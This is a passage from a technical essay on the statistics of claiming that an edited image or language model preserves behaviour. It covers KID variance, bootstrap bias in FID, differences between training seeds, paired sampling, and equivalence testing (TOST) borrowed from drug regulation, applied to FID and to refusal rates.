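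With more features and other kernels, the estimate between identical distributions follows a weighted sum of such terms. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Gao and Shao, 2021) proves for a large class of kernels that this sum can approach a normal distribution if the number of features grows along with the number of images. Assuming this for image features would be risky because they vary mostly along a few directions. *M3-Score* uses 384 features and 500 images and describes the distribution under no change as "highly non-Gaussian". It gets its p-value from a permutation test instead, which pools the two sets, randomly reassigns the labels 500 times and recomputes the score each time.

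The bootstrap is less suitable. It resamples images with replacement, so some appear more than once, and the estimator treats the copies as separate images. This brings back the self-similarity that the unbiased estimator excludes, so the resampled scores centre on the plug-in value. *M3-Score* gives a bootstrap interval of 0.071 to 0.080 around an estimate of 0.073, and this effect may explain why the interval extends so much further above the estimate than below it.

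A lightly edited model, scored against the original model's output, falls between the two cases. ζ₁ is positive but small, since it shrinks roughly in proportion to the population KID, and both terms can matter at ordinary sample sizes. A formula that keeps only the ζ₁ term will give error bars that are too short. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) estimates both terms without bias when the two sets have different sizes. Unequal sizes can be useful because, by Gao and Shao's variance formula for identical distributions, going from n images in each set to a practically unlimited reference set halves the standard deviation.

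### Averages over subsets of 1,000 images

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so Bińkowski and colleagues recommended computing KID on small subsets and averaging the results. For two of their datasets, CelebA (celebrity faces) and LSUN (bedrooms), they had 25,000 generated and 25,000 real images. They drew 1,000 of each kind without replacement, computed KID, and repeated this 100 times. Other papers copied the procedure, including *A Characteristic Function Approach to Deep Implicit Generative Modeling* (2019).

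The average of the subset scores is unbiased, but its error bar is harder to interpret. On CelebA, the generators WGAN-GP and Cramér GAN scored 0.022 and 0.025, each with 0.001 in brackets. According to the table's caption, the bracketed number is the standard deviation of the 100 scores. It describes how much a KID computed from 1,000 images varies, not the standard error of the average, which draws on nearly 25,000 images.

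The 100 subsets overlap, so the standard error is larger than the 0.001/√100 = 0.0001 that independent subsets would give. With 1,000 images per subset, each of the 25,000 images is used four times on average, and any two subsets share about 40 images from each pool. When the distributions clearly differ, 25,000 images give as much information as 25 independent subsets, so the standard error can't fall below 0.001/√25 = 0.0002 however many subsets the evaluator draws. For 100 subsets it is about 0.00022.

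The gap between the two generators is 0.003. If the bracketed values were standard errors, that would be about 2 standard errors of the difference. It is 21 standard errors if we treat the subsets as independent, and nearly 10 if we allow for their overlap. All three figures are rough, because a printed 0.001 could be anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015. The evidence that these two trained networks differ in KID is therefore much stronger than it would appear if we read the bracketed values as standard errors.

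This misreading makes preservation claims look better supported than they are. If an edit raised KID from 0.022 to 0.023 with the same brackets, the scores would look indistinguishable, although the change would be about three standard errors.

Even the correct standard error measures only the variation from generating new images with one trained copy of each network. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, found that retraining a model with a new seed moved FID 3.2 times as much as generating new images from the same trained model. Gruber and Buettner (2024), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, prove that the expected squared MMD contains a term for variation between training runs.

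The LSUN results also illustrate how the error depends on the distance between the two sets of images. At 1,000 images per subset, the worst generator had a KID of 0.370 with a standard deviation of 0.003. For real test photographs, both are listed as 0.000, so the standard deviation was below 0.0005. An error bar from a comparison with outside photographs therefore doesn't apply to a comparison with the original model's own images. Three decimal places are also too few for reporting a comparison with the original model's images.

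Cutting the 25,000 images into 25 separate blocks solves the overlap problem. The 25 scores are then independent, so their standard deviation divided by √25 is a valid standard error for their average. With enough blocks, the average is also close to normal, even if the distributions are identical. Near zero, however, the average has five times the standard deviation of a single estimate from all 25,000 images. That single estimate needs 625 million mixed similarities, which a current graphics processor can compute in seconds.

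### Testing which model is closer to the reference

To compare two models, an evaluator needs the standard error of the difference between their KIDs. Adding up the two separate variances would usually overstate it, because both scores depend on the same reference images and an unusual batch of them shifts both. Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015), in *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models*, estimate this covariance and use it in a test. With n images in each set, the test statistic is

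z = (KID of edited model − KID of original) / √[(σₑ² + σₒ² − 2c)/n]

where σₑ²/n and σₒ²/n are the variances of the two KID estimates and c/n is their covariance. The null hypothesis is that the edited model is at least as close to the reference as the original, and a large positive z rejects it. In simulations the test had more power than a version that split the reference set in two to make the scores independent. The team also trained pairs of image generators on different amounts of data, and the test's preferences closely followed the expected ones.

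The normal approximation requires both models to differ from the reference, as they do when the reference is a collection of outside photographs. With such a reference, the difference between the scores is approximately normal even if the edit changed nothing, and Sutherland's formula for its variance shows that the noise from the reference images nearly cancels. If the reference is the original model's output, the condition fails because the original model doesn't differ from the reference.

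A small z does not show that the models are equally close. Bińkowski and colleagues used the test during training to check whether a network had improved over its state 20,000 steps earlier, and halved the learning rate when the test failed to find an improvement three times in a row. That rule is sensible for a training schedule, where a wrong decision only wastes some time. A developer who reads the same result as proof of preservation makes the mistake in premise 4, and needs an equivalence test on MMD instead. The two-towns problem also remains, since two models can be equally far from the photographs and far from each other.

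### Changes that a cubic kernel cannot register

A population KID of 0 guarantees only that moments up to the third order match, so an edit can still change how often extreme values occur.

For example, suppose a feature follows N(0, 1) in the original model's images. After an edit, 1% of images have a value of +5 or −5, split equally, and the other 99% follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.758. The mean, variance and skewness do not change. If the other features are independent of this one and unchanged, KID and FID are both exactly 0. Yet the share of images with values at least 5 from the mean has risen from less than one in a million to one in a hundred.

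A Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/2), does respond to this edit. The squared MMD computed on that feature alone is about 0.003. With 1,000 images in each set, this is about four times the standard deviation the estimate would have if nothing had changed. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, which means that its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

That guarantee applies to population values. With a limited sample, MMD with a characteristic kernel may detect little beyond the simplest differences. Gao and Shao describe earlier work on data with far more features than samples, where MMD tests mainly detected differences in the features' means and in their total variance. Their own test can detect finer differences, including higher-order ones, when the number of features is more moderate.

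The score also depends on the kernel's width, because a very wide Gaussian treats all images as similar and a very narrow one treats them all as different. *M3-Score* averages over five widths, scaled to the median squared distance among the real and generated images together. An edit that changes the generated images therefore also changes the kernel, so the before and after scores are not quite on the same scale. Bounliphone and colleagues avoid this by averaging the median distances from the two comparisons and using one kernel for both models.

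### CMMD

In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) proposed CMMD, which combines a Gaussian kernel with CLIP features. They argued that Inception represents the varied content of modern text-to-image models poorly and that its features are not Gaussian. Their *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (2024) gives an example with two features. The reference is a round Gaussian cloud, and the other distribution consists of four smaller clouds placed evenly around the same centre. If the small clouds are narrow enough to keep the total variance the same, FID is 0. KID's cubic kernel also gives 0, because both distributions are symmetric about the centre and so their third-order moments about it are zero. A Gaussian kernel gives a positive distance.

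This is a good argument for the kernel, but CMMD also replaced the features, as *TRIG* (2026) points out. When CMMD and FID disagree about a model, the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the kernel or the features caused it.

CMMD is also a single number, and *CADMA* (2026) argues that neither it nor FID separates the quality of individual images from their diversity. When CMMD is measured against an outside reference, an edit that made images more realistic but less varied could leave the score unchanged, and the developer would report that nothing had changed.

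The features are a harder problem than the kernel, because no kernel can recover information the features leave out. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that networks trained for recognition learn to ignore texture and sharpness, which people notice, and that switching from Inception to CLIP or DINO does not remove this limitation. The loss can be larger for images other than everyday photographs. *M3-Score* tested how well different features separate real brain scans from generated ones, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. CLIP features reached 0.582, barely above Inception's 0.555, while features from a network trained on radiology images reached 0.819. In the same study, CMMD scored synthetic chest CT scans as closer to real brain MRI than a weak brain MRI generator's output was.

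## How much scores vary between samples and training runs

Premise 3 requires random variation to be small compared with a change that would matter. The size of that variation depends on whether the evaluator only generates new images or also retrains the network.

Dufour and colleagues measured how much FID varies between samples and between training runs. They trained 25 copies of SiT-B/2, the second smallest in a family of four image generators, on ImageNet, changing only the training seed. Each network produced ten sets of 50,000 images from ten sampling seeds, which gave 250 scores with an average of 34.74. The standard deviation of a single network's ten scores was 0.137 on average, while the standard deviation of the 25 networks' average scores was 0.438. The 250 scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69.

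The figure of 0.438 comes from only 25 networks. If their averages are normally distributed, its 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.61. Even at the lower end, retraining changes the score far more than resampling does. About 91% of the variance of a single score comes from training, so generating more images does little to reduce it. Scoring one of these networks ten times would give a 95% interval of about ±0.1 for its average, and the averages of most of the other 24 networks would probably fall outside that interval.

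### Where the training variation comes from

The training seed determines the network's initial weights, the order of the training images, and the random noise mixed into those images at every step. Dufour and colleagues repeated the experiment, varying only one of these at a time.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of network averages | Relative to varying all three |
|---|---|---|
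| All three | 0.438 | 100% |
| Training noise | 0.336 | 77% |
| Initial weights | 0.294 | 67% |
| Order of the images | 0.221 | 51% |
| None | 0.047 | 11% |

Standard deviations do not add up, so these percentages are not shares of a whole. Variances would add up if the sources acted separately, but the three single-source variances come to 129% of the full variance. One explanation is that the sources interact. In a further experiment, the team combined ten sets of initial weights with 15 pairings of image order and noise. Most sets of weights ranked in the top three under some pairings and the bottom three under others. Such an interaction counts towards the variance of each source involved, which inflates the total. The excess could also be chance, since each standard deviation in the table has a standard error of about 14%.

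In the last row, the runs shared all their seeds and differed only in tiny rounding errors from running on several processors. Their final weights typically differed by 5 to 6% of their overall size, but FID barely changed. The difference in weights between two runs therefore doesn't reliably predict their difference in FID.

### Larger networks, longer training and guidance

The spread between networks persists in larger models and with longer training. Dufour and colleagues followed all four sizes of SiT from 200,000 to 2 million training steps and computed the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation between networks divided by their mean FID. The CoV stayed between 0.74% and 2.06%, with a median of 1.30%. For the largest size, mean FID fell from 27.5 to 14.5 and the standard deviation from 0.44 to 0.20, so the CoV fell only from 1.61% to 1.42%. The luckiest network of that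 size needed 1 million steps to reach the FID that the unluckiest reached after 2 million.

From the median CoV they derive a 95% interval for the mean FID of a recipe, given N networks with ten sets of images each:

±1.96 × CoV × FID/√N

At an FID of 15, the interval is ±0.38 for one network and ±0.17 for five. Dufour and colleagues recommend 25 networks for an interval narrower than ±0.1, though 15 are enough by their formula. The interval is for the average plug-in score at 50,000 images, which is itself biased, so training more networks does not remove the bias.

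Comparing two recipes requires a wider interval because both scores vary. With one network per recipe, the difference must exceed 1.96 × √2 × 1.3%, or 3.6% of the FID, to be significant at the 5% level. The paper gives several thresholds below which a gap can be ignored, from 1.3% in its abstract to 3–4% in its discussion of scale, and only the highest is consistent with the 3.6% figure.

The figures above come from networks without classifier-free guidance, a common technique that exaggerates the effect of the class label or caption at each step of generation. The team also tested the networks with guidance, choosing the strength that gave the lowest FID separately for each of the 250 combinations of network and sampling seed. Mean FID fell to 7.42 and the CoV to 0.67%, about half its previous value. Changing the training seed still moved the score 1.9 times as much as changing the sampling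 seed. Eight of the 25 networks also moved five or more places in the ranking.

Setting the guidance strength wrong by 0.05 added about as much noise as drawing new images. This complicates before-and-after comparisons, since an edit may shift the best guidance strength. Testing both models at the original's setting shows what happens to users who leave the setting alone, while retuning the edited model shows the best it can do. An evaluator should choose between these tests before seeing the scores.

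The figures also don't apply to other scores. With DINOv2 features, retraining moved the Fréchet distance 4.8 times as much as resampling. For recall, the share of real images that lie close to some generated image in feature space, retraining had only 0.28 times the effect of resampling. Dufour and colleagues describe 1.3% as a calibration target for SiT on ImageNet, not a universal constant.

### One edited model or an editing method

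A preservation claim can be about one model or about a method, and that determines which of these variances it needs to account for. *Obliviate* could claim that its edited copy of Janus-Pro draws ordinary pictures as well as the original does, or that its method preserves image generators in general.

The first claim concerns two fixed networks, so only the sampling variance matters. This claim is enough for a company deciding whether to release a particular edited model. *Obliviate* reports no standard error, but we can roughly estimate one from the SiT results, where a single network's scores had a standard deviation of 0.4% of FID at 50,000 images. If Janus-Pro's scores had the same relative noise, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.15 with 10,000 images from each network. The reported change of −0.08 would then have a 95% interval from about −0.38 to +0.22, without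 accounting for bias.

An interval of this kind gives no information about what another run of the edit would produce. *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* (2026) resamples 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images to get intervals for FID, and states that these intervals describe the noise for a fixed trained generator, not the variance between training seeds.

The claim about the method needs repeated edits on several base models. Suppose an evaluator takes B base models, edits each one R times with new training seeds, and measures the change in FID K times per edit with new images for both models. The variance of the average change is

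σ²_base/B + σ²_edit/(BR) + σ²_sample/(BRK)

Here σ_base is the standard deviation of the method's average effect across base models, σ_edit is the standard deviation between repeated edits of the same base, and σ_sample is the standard deviation between repeated measurements of the same pair. Suppose these are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.19. Ten measurements of one edited model give a standard error of 0.37 for the method's average effect, while two measurements of each of five edited models, each from a different base, give 0.17. With a single base model, the standard error cannot fall below 0.3 however many times the evaluator repeats the edit.

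With five base models, the evaluator also has only five independent results from which to estimate the standard error, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96.

It would be wrong to use 0.438 for either σ_base or σ_edit. Each change compares an edited model with its own original, so much of the random variation from training the original affects both scores and cancels. Dufour and colleagues also trained every network from scratch, whereas an edit starts from trained weights and may alter them only slightly. The edit's seed could matter much less, or not at all if the editing procedure is deterministic. Measuring its effect requires repeating the edit with different seeds.

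### An interval for the difference

For a given pair of models, the evaluator can reduce the sampling error by generating both sets of images from the same prompts and the same initial noise. A diffusion model with a deterministic sampler turns a prompt and a noise pattern into exactly one image, and a lightly edited copy will usually turn them into a similar one. If a batch happens to contain unusual images, both scores shift together. When both scores have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, their difference has standard deviation

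σ√(2(1 − ρ))

With σ = 0.137, the standard deviation of the score difference is 0.194 for unpaired images and 0.061 for paired images with a correlation of 0.9. Matching that precision without pairing would take ten times as many images. The gain from pairing is smaller if the edit changes most images substantially. It may also be smaller for a model like Janus-Pro, which builds an image one piece at a time, because an early difference can alter everything generated after it.

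Sharing prompts is already common. Ryu, Salzmann and Javed (2026), in *Q-Drift*, tested a correction for image generators compressed by quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. They scored the full-precision, compressed and corrected models on the same 5,000 prompts. Sharing the noise as well takes little extra work, but the evaluator then has to keep the pairs together when estimating the error:

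1. Generate both sets from the same prompts and noise, and number the pairs.
2. Correct each FID for bias and subtract. This is the estimate of the change.
3. Draw pair numbers at random with replacement, take those images from both models, and recompute the difference. Repeat this several hundred times.
4. Use the standard deviation of the recomputed differences as the standard error, and report the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

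If each prompt has several images, step 3 should draw whole prompts rather than individual images, because images from one prompt are not independent. If the reference set is itself a sample from the population of interest, each repetition should also resample the reference set once and use that resample for both models.

Pairing reduces only the random error. It leaves the difference in bias unchanged, so step 2 is still necessary.

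### Why the ordinary bootstrap misleads

Step 3 is a bootstrap. For a single score, the simplest version takes the middle 95% of the resampled scores as the interval. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bernoulli Flow Models* for a generator that works with binary data. They generated 50,000 images for each of three datasets and resampled each set of images 50 times.

| Dataset | FID of the 50,000 images | Mean of resampled FIDs | 95% bootstrap interval |
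|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 5.86 | 6.14 | 6.03 to 6.22 |
| Churches | 5.32 | 5.59 | 5.50 to 5.67 |
| Faces | 10.87 | 11.21 | 11.11 to 11.36 |

None of the intervals contains the original score. Mo and colleagues explain that drawing with replacement leaves fewer distinct images in each resample. More precisely, resampling adds noise to the mean and covariance on top of the original sampling noise, and both rounds of noise bias FID upward. If the original score has a bias of K/n, a resampled score has a bias of about 2K/n. The population value for bedrooms is probably below 5.86, but the whole interval is above 5.86.

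The size of the shift estimates the bias in the original score. For bedrooms, the shift is 6.14 − 5.86 = 0.28, and subtracting this from 5.86 puts the population value near 5.58. Reflecting the interval around 5.86 gives a much more plausible range of 5.50 to 5.69, although 50 resamples are too few to determine its endpoints precisely.

The same calculation gives a rough check on premise 2. Mo and colleagues also scored an older model, whose FIDs on the three datasets were higher than the new model's by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.59. Resampling shifted the older model's scores by 0.27, 0.24 and 0.33, and the new model's by 0.28, 0.27 and 0.34. The two biases therefore seem to differ by only 0.01 to 0.03, which is small compared with the gaps between these models but would matter more for a reported change of 0.08.

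Correcting every resampled score for bias does not fix the interval, because the resamples come from the same 50,000 images. Extrapolating to unlimited resampled images gives the score of those 50,000, which is the biased 5.86. Step 4 therefore takes only the standard deviation from the resamples and centres the interval on the corrected estimate. *ORCA* (2026), a study of text-to-image failures, likewise reports the standard deviation over 100 resamples of 30,000 images, with a fixed reference set, but does not correct the FID itself.

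*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) partly addresses this problem by using resamples of 15,823 images, which contain about 10,000 distinct ones, to match an FID computed on 10,000. The fix is only partial because the repeated images add noise. For the leading part of FID's bias, a resample as large as its pool is equivalent to half as many independent images, here about 7,900, so the bias is still about 26% larger than with 10,000.

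The number of resamples also matters. *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (2026) computes 95% intervals from only ten resamples. Even the range from the lowest to the highest of ten independent draws contains an eleventh draw only 82% of the time.

A bootstrap can still indicate that a sample is too small. In *Medical diffusion on a budget*, de Wilde, Saha and colleagues (2024) adapted an image generator to prostate scans and computed a Fréchet distance on 1,000 images, using a network trained on medical images. The score was 2.87, with a bootstrap interval from 1.34 to 5.32. Of the 12 other settings they tried, 11 scored within that range, and they judged that the scores alone could not support firm conclusions.

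However, *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) warns against treating overlap between two models' intervals as a sign of no significant difference, and recommends an interval for the difference itself. On the churches dataset, for example, the older model's interval of 5.66 to 5.77 slightly overlaps the new model's. But the standard deviations are 0.03 and 0.04, so if the two errors are independent, the gap of 0.15 is about three standard errors.

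### Comparing likelihoods instead

Gao, Sun and Su (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison*, avoid FID's bias by comparing models on a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the real distribution to the model's. This is the average, over real images, of the logarithm of the real density divided by the model's density. Nobody knows the real density, but it appears in both models' divergences and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is the average over real test images of

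log p₁(image) − log p₂(image)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' densities. This is a plain average, so it is unbiased and has an ordinary standard error.

In simulations on ten-dimensional data, with 1,000 test points and 1,000 repetitions, the 90% intervals contained the true difference close to 90% of the time. Resampling intervals for the difference in Wasserstein distance, the distance that FID computes between Gaussians, failed because their estimates were biased. Intervals based on MMD were valid but had less power.

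The method depends on accurate densities. When Gao and colleagues approximated them with a trained network, coverage was 90.6%. It fell to 84.2% when they deliberately disturbed the approximation by a small amount, and to 46.2% under the largest disturbance. Inaccurate densities bias the estimate, so the interval can miss the true difference, much as the bootstrap interval for FID does.

On CIFAR-10, a diffusion model had an FID of 4.67 when run with 50 steps and 4.16 with 100. The interval for the difference in likelihood was −17.40 to −16.63, clearly in favour of 100 steps, while the interval for the difference in KID included zero. The greater power of the likelihood comparison makes small changes easier to detect, but it does not show that they matter. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a difference of 17 nats is only about 0.008 bits per value.

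A developer could apply this test to an original model and its edited copy if both allow density calculations. The interval would apply only to that pair, because it accounts for variation from the choice of test images but not for variation between repeated edits. Gao and colleagues caution that a better score does not mean a model is safe.

### Resizing and compression

Some errors are the same in every repetition, so neither new seeds nor resampling will reveal them. Inception takes images of a fixed size, so evaluators have to resize all others. Shrinking an image without first smoothing it creates false patterns such as jagged edges, an effect called aliasing. JPEG compression discards fine detail. According to Dufour and colleagues, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu showed in 2022 that aliasing and JPEG compression could each shift FID by as much as the improvements papers were then claiming. The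 2022 work led to Clean-FID, a standard procedure for preparing images and computing the score.

The main precaution in a before-and-after comparison is to process both models' images with the same code and save them in the same file format. Copying the original model's FID from an earlier paper skips this precaution. Similarly, Mo and colleagues retrained the older model on their own machines because its published scores came from a different training environment.

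Processing both sets of images the same way may not cancel the error. If an edit blurs fine detail that JPEG compression would have removed anyway, the two sets will look more alike after compression than before, and the comparison will understate the damage.

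## The difference between finding no difference and showing equivalence

Suppose an evaluator has corrected a score for bias and has a sound standard error for its change after an edit. The change is small and not statistically significant. Many evaluators would report that the edit had no effect, and premise 4 concerns this inference.

A significance test assumes that the true difference is zero. It rejects that assumption if a difference at least as large as the measured one would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. When the test does not reject it, the true difference may be negligible, or it may be large and the experiment too small or noisy to detect it. According to *Beyond “non-significant” results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026), reading such a result as "no difference" is still among the most common errors in science.

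The standard warning against treating a failure to find a difference as evidence of equivalence comes from medicine. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of finding the difference its planners considered worthwhile. Its report concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. In another example, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant benefit, but the pooled results showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

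Very large experiments have the opposite problem, because they can detect differences too small to matter. If an evaluator tests a million prompts before and after a change to a model, and its refusal rate rises from 5.0% to 5.1%, the increase is more than three standard errors and highly significant, though few users would notice it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) puts this as "Detection is not certification" in an audit of compressed models.

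### How drug regulators dealt with the problem

Regulators approve a generic drug on evidence that it behaves like the original. In a typical study, volunteers take both products at different times, and researchers compare how much of the drug reaches the blood. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to judge these studies by what *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) calls the power approach. The agency declared two products equivalent if their difference was not statistically significant and the study had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect the largest acceptable difference.

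The power requirement rules out very small studies, but Schuirmann, a statistician at the FDA, showed that the power approach fails for precise ones. Suppose the limit for equivalence is 20 units and two small studies both measure a difference of 10, one with a standard error of 6 and the other with a standard error of 2. The power approach finds equivalence in the noisy study, where 10 is not significantly different from zero, but not in the precise study, where it is. Yet the precise study gives much better evidence that the true difference is below 20.

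The rule also had no fixed error rate. With the usual settings, the chance of declaring equivalence for products that differ by exactly the limit could reach 6% in a study of about 12 people and nearly 10% in a larger one, and it approaches 20% as studies grow. Only the FDA ever adopted the power approach, according to the bioequivalence consultancy BEBAC, and it is now of historical interest. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, note that researchers elsewhere still use this reasoning when they defend null claims by combining a non-significant result with a large sample.

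### Two one-sided tests

Schuirmann's alternative swaps the hypotheses. The evaluator assumes that the models differ by at least the equivalence margin m, the smallest difference that would matter, and needs evidence to reject this. Let d be the measured change, with positive values meaning worse, and SE its standard error. The two one-sided tests (TOST) procedure is then:

1. Declare m before collecting the data.
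2. Reject "worse by m or more" if (m − d)/SE is at least 1.645.
3. Reject "better by m or more" if (d + m)/SE is at least 1.645.
4. Claim equivalence only if both tests reject.

Each test has an error rate of 5%, because a standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 with probability 0.05. (With only a few independent observations, a larger value from the t distribution replaces 1.645.) Running two tests requires no correction. If the edited model is truly worse by m or more, a false claim of equivalence requires an error in step 2, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the model is truly better by m or more, the same holds for step 3.

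Rearranging the two conditions shows that TOST at the 5% level amounts to checking whether the ordinary 90% confidence interval, from d − 1.645 SE to d + 1.645 SE, lies between −m and m. The confidence level is 90% because the interval leaves out 5% on each side.

TOST gives sensible results for the two studies above. It shows equivalence in the precise study, where the measured difference is five standard errors below the limit, and is inconclusive for the noisy one.

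Under FDA's *M13A Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024), two products are bioequivalent if the rate and extent of absorption of one, relative to the other, lie within predefined limits. The usual criterion, according to the draft guideline quoted in the forum thread *ICH M13A*, is that the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages must lie between 80% and 125%. An older convention allowed a difference of 20% either way. But analysts usually work with logarithms of these measurements, and on that scale 80% is as far from 100% as 125% is, not 120%, because 1/0.80 = 1.25.

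The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is stricter for trials that measure whether patients get better. Its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses 95% intervals, which lower the error rate to 2.5%. The choice of interval can decide a close case. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares listeners' ratings of a small model and GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale, with an equivalence margin of 0.25. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.002 to 0.229, so the models pass as equivalent. A 95% interval from the same data would end at about 0.25, which is the margin.

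A non-inferiority test uses only step 2. Passing it shows that the new model is not worse by more than m, but the model may be better by any amount. This is enough to claim no degradation, but an evaluator needs both tests to claim that behaviour is preserved, because that means it has stayed the same. For example, a safeguarded model that refuses far fewer harmless requests than before has not degraded on that measure, but its behaviour has changed, and it may also be refusing fewer harmful requests.

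TOST fixes only premise 4. If the bias of a score differs between the models, the whole confidence interval is shifted by that difference. In the earlier invented example of an edit that reduced diversity, TOST with 10,000 images would indicate equivalence within 2 points almost every time, although the true FID rose by 3.3.

### What 500 prompts can show

Suppose a developer adds a safeguard to a language model and wants to show that the model doesn't refuse more harmless requests than before. An evaluator sends 500 harmless prompts to the original model and another 500 to the safeguarded one. Each model refuses 25, or 5%, so the measured change is zero.

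The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95/500), or 1.38 percentage points, so the 90% interval is 0 ± 2.3 points. If the developer had declared a margin of 1 point, the result would fail both TOST and the non-inferiority test. The data are compatible with a rise of 2.2 points, or over 40% more refusals.

The four possible combinations of the two kinds of test look like this, again with a margin of 1 point:

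| Prompts per model | Refusals before → after | 95% interval for the change | 90% interval | Significantly different from 0? | Equivalent within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.0% → 5.0% | −2.7 to +2.7 | −2.3 to +2.3 | No | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 5.0% → 5.1% | −0.5 to +0.7 | −0.4 to +0.6 | No | Yes |
| 50,000 | 5.0% → 5.5% | +0.2 to +0.8 | +0.3 to +0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| 2,000 | 5.0% → 8.0% | +1.5 to +4.5 | +1.7 to +4.3 | Yes | Not shown |

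An evaluator who looked only at significance would report "no change" for the 500 prompts and "a change" for the 50,000, although only the larger experiment supports a claim of preservation. Real data can also show a difference that is statistically significant but small enough to count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, finds the two languages equivalent within 10 points for all 12 models that scored high enough to test. Four of those models score significantly differently in the two languages in a paired comparison, but by no more than 4.8 points.

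The last row needs one more check, because a significant change that fails TOST is not necessarily larger than the margin. With 1,000 prompts per model instead of 2,000, the 95% interval would run from 0.8 to 5.2 and include changes below 1 point. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (Fitzgerald, 2024) recommends a procedure that adds tests for a change beyond the margin in either direction. Under this procedure, a change is practically significant only if the 95% interval lies entirely outside the margin. Otherwise, the result can be "inconclusive".

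### How many prompts the claim needs

With a 5% refusal rate and a measured change of exactly zero, it takes about 2,600 prompts per model for the 90% interval to fit inside a 1-point margin. That is too few to plan for, because two models with the same true refusal rate will almost never score exactly the same, and with 2,600 prompts even the slightest measured difference makes the equivalence test fail.

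For an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, the number of prompts per model is

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.282)²/m²

where p is the refusal rate. For p = 0.05 and m = 0.01, n is about 8,100. Halving the margin multiplies this by four.

This formula has 1.282 where the usual sample-size formula has 0.842. A standard normal variable exceeds 0.842 with probability 20%, which is the right allowance for a test that can fail in only one direction. An equivalence test can fail because the estimate is too high or too low, so a total failure rate of 20% leaves 10% for each direction, and the corresponding value is 1.282. Using 0.842 would give about 5,900 prompts, which is correct for a non-inferiority test but would give TOST a power of only 60%.

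The calculation also assumes that the safeguard did not change the true refusal rate. If it raised refusals from 5% to 5.5%, the models would still be equivalent within 1 point, but the estimated difference would centre on 0.5 points, halfway to the margin. An 80% chance of passing would then require about 24,600 prompts per model. Sending the same prompts to both models usually reduces the number of prompts needed, as pairing images reduces the error of an FID difference.

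Sampling 20 answers to each of 500 prompts gives 10,000 observations, but answers to the same prompt are correlated. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) warns against treating such observations as independent, an error called pseudoreplication. If a model refuses each prompt either all 20 times or never, the extra answers add no information about other prompts, and the true 90% interval is still about ±2.3 points. A formula that treats all 10,000 answers as independent gives ±0.5, which leads to a false claim of equivalence. An evaluator looking for a difference has the same incentive to understate the standard error, but in an equivalence test, doing so favors the conclusion that nothing changed.

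### How often published null claims fail

Fitzgerald measured how well null claims hold up in economics. The sample was 81 articles published in five leading journals between 2020 and 2023, whose abstracts made 135 claims that an effect was absent or negligible. Fitzgerald reproduced 876 estimates behind these claims and ran an equivalence test on each, using a deliberately generous margin.

One margin was 0.2 standard deviations of the outcome, and 36–39% of the estimates failed the equivalence test at that margin, depending on how the audit weighted claims and articles. The other was a partial correlation of 0.1, at which 61–63% failed. More than a quarter of all published effects in economics are smaller than that. In a survey of 62 researchers, the median respondent considered failure rates of about 11–13% acceptable but predicted 35–38%.

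A failed equivalence test means that the data can't rule out an effect as large as the margin, not that an effect exists. Fitzgerald found that imprecise estimates contributed more to the failures than large estimates did. Economists are often limited to existing data, but someone evaluating a generative model can usually generate more samples.

The failure rate depends on the margin. The correlation-based rate falls to the 13% that researchers would accept only if a correlation of 0.317 is treated as negligible, and nearly three quarters of published effects in economics are smaller than that.

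### Choosing the margin

In the refusals example, the developer can base the margin on the consequences of extra refusals. If a service handles a million harmless requests a day, an extra percentage point means 10,000 more refusals a day, which the developer can weigh against what the safeguard prevents. The same margin would be far too wide for a rare and serious failure. If a model gives dangerous instructions in 0.1% of conversations, a 1-point margin would let the rate rise almost elevenfold.

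Choosing the equivalence margin is a judgement about the use of the model. Schuirmann writes that in drug testing, experts in pharmaceutics and medicine set the limits, "not … the statistician". Developers who set their own margins have an interest in wide ones, so Fitzgerald suggests asking independent experts or affected people for the smallest effect they would consider meaningful, and using the median answer.

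This is much harder to do for FID, because people don't directly perceive a change in FID. By the rough estimate in the previous section, Janus-Pro's FID could have risen by about 0.2 after the edit, and we can't tell from the score alone whether that increase would matter to anyone.

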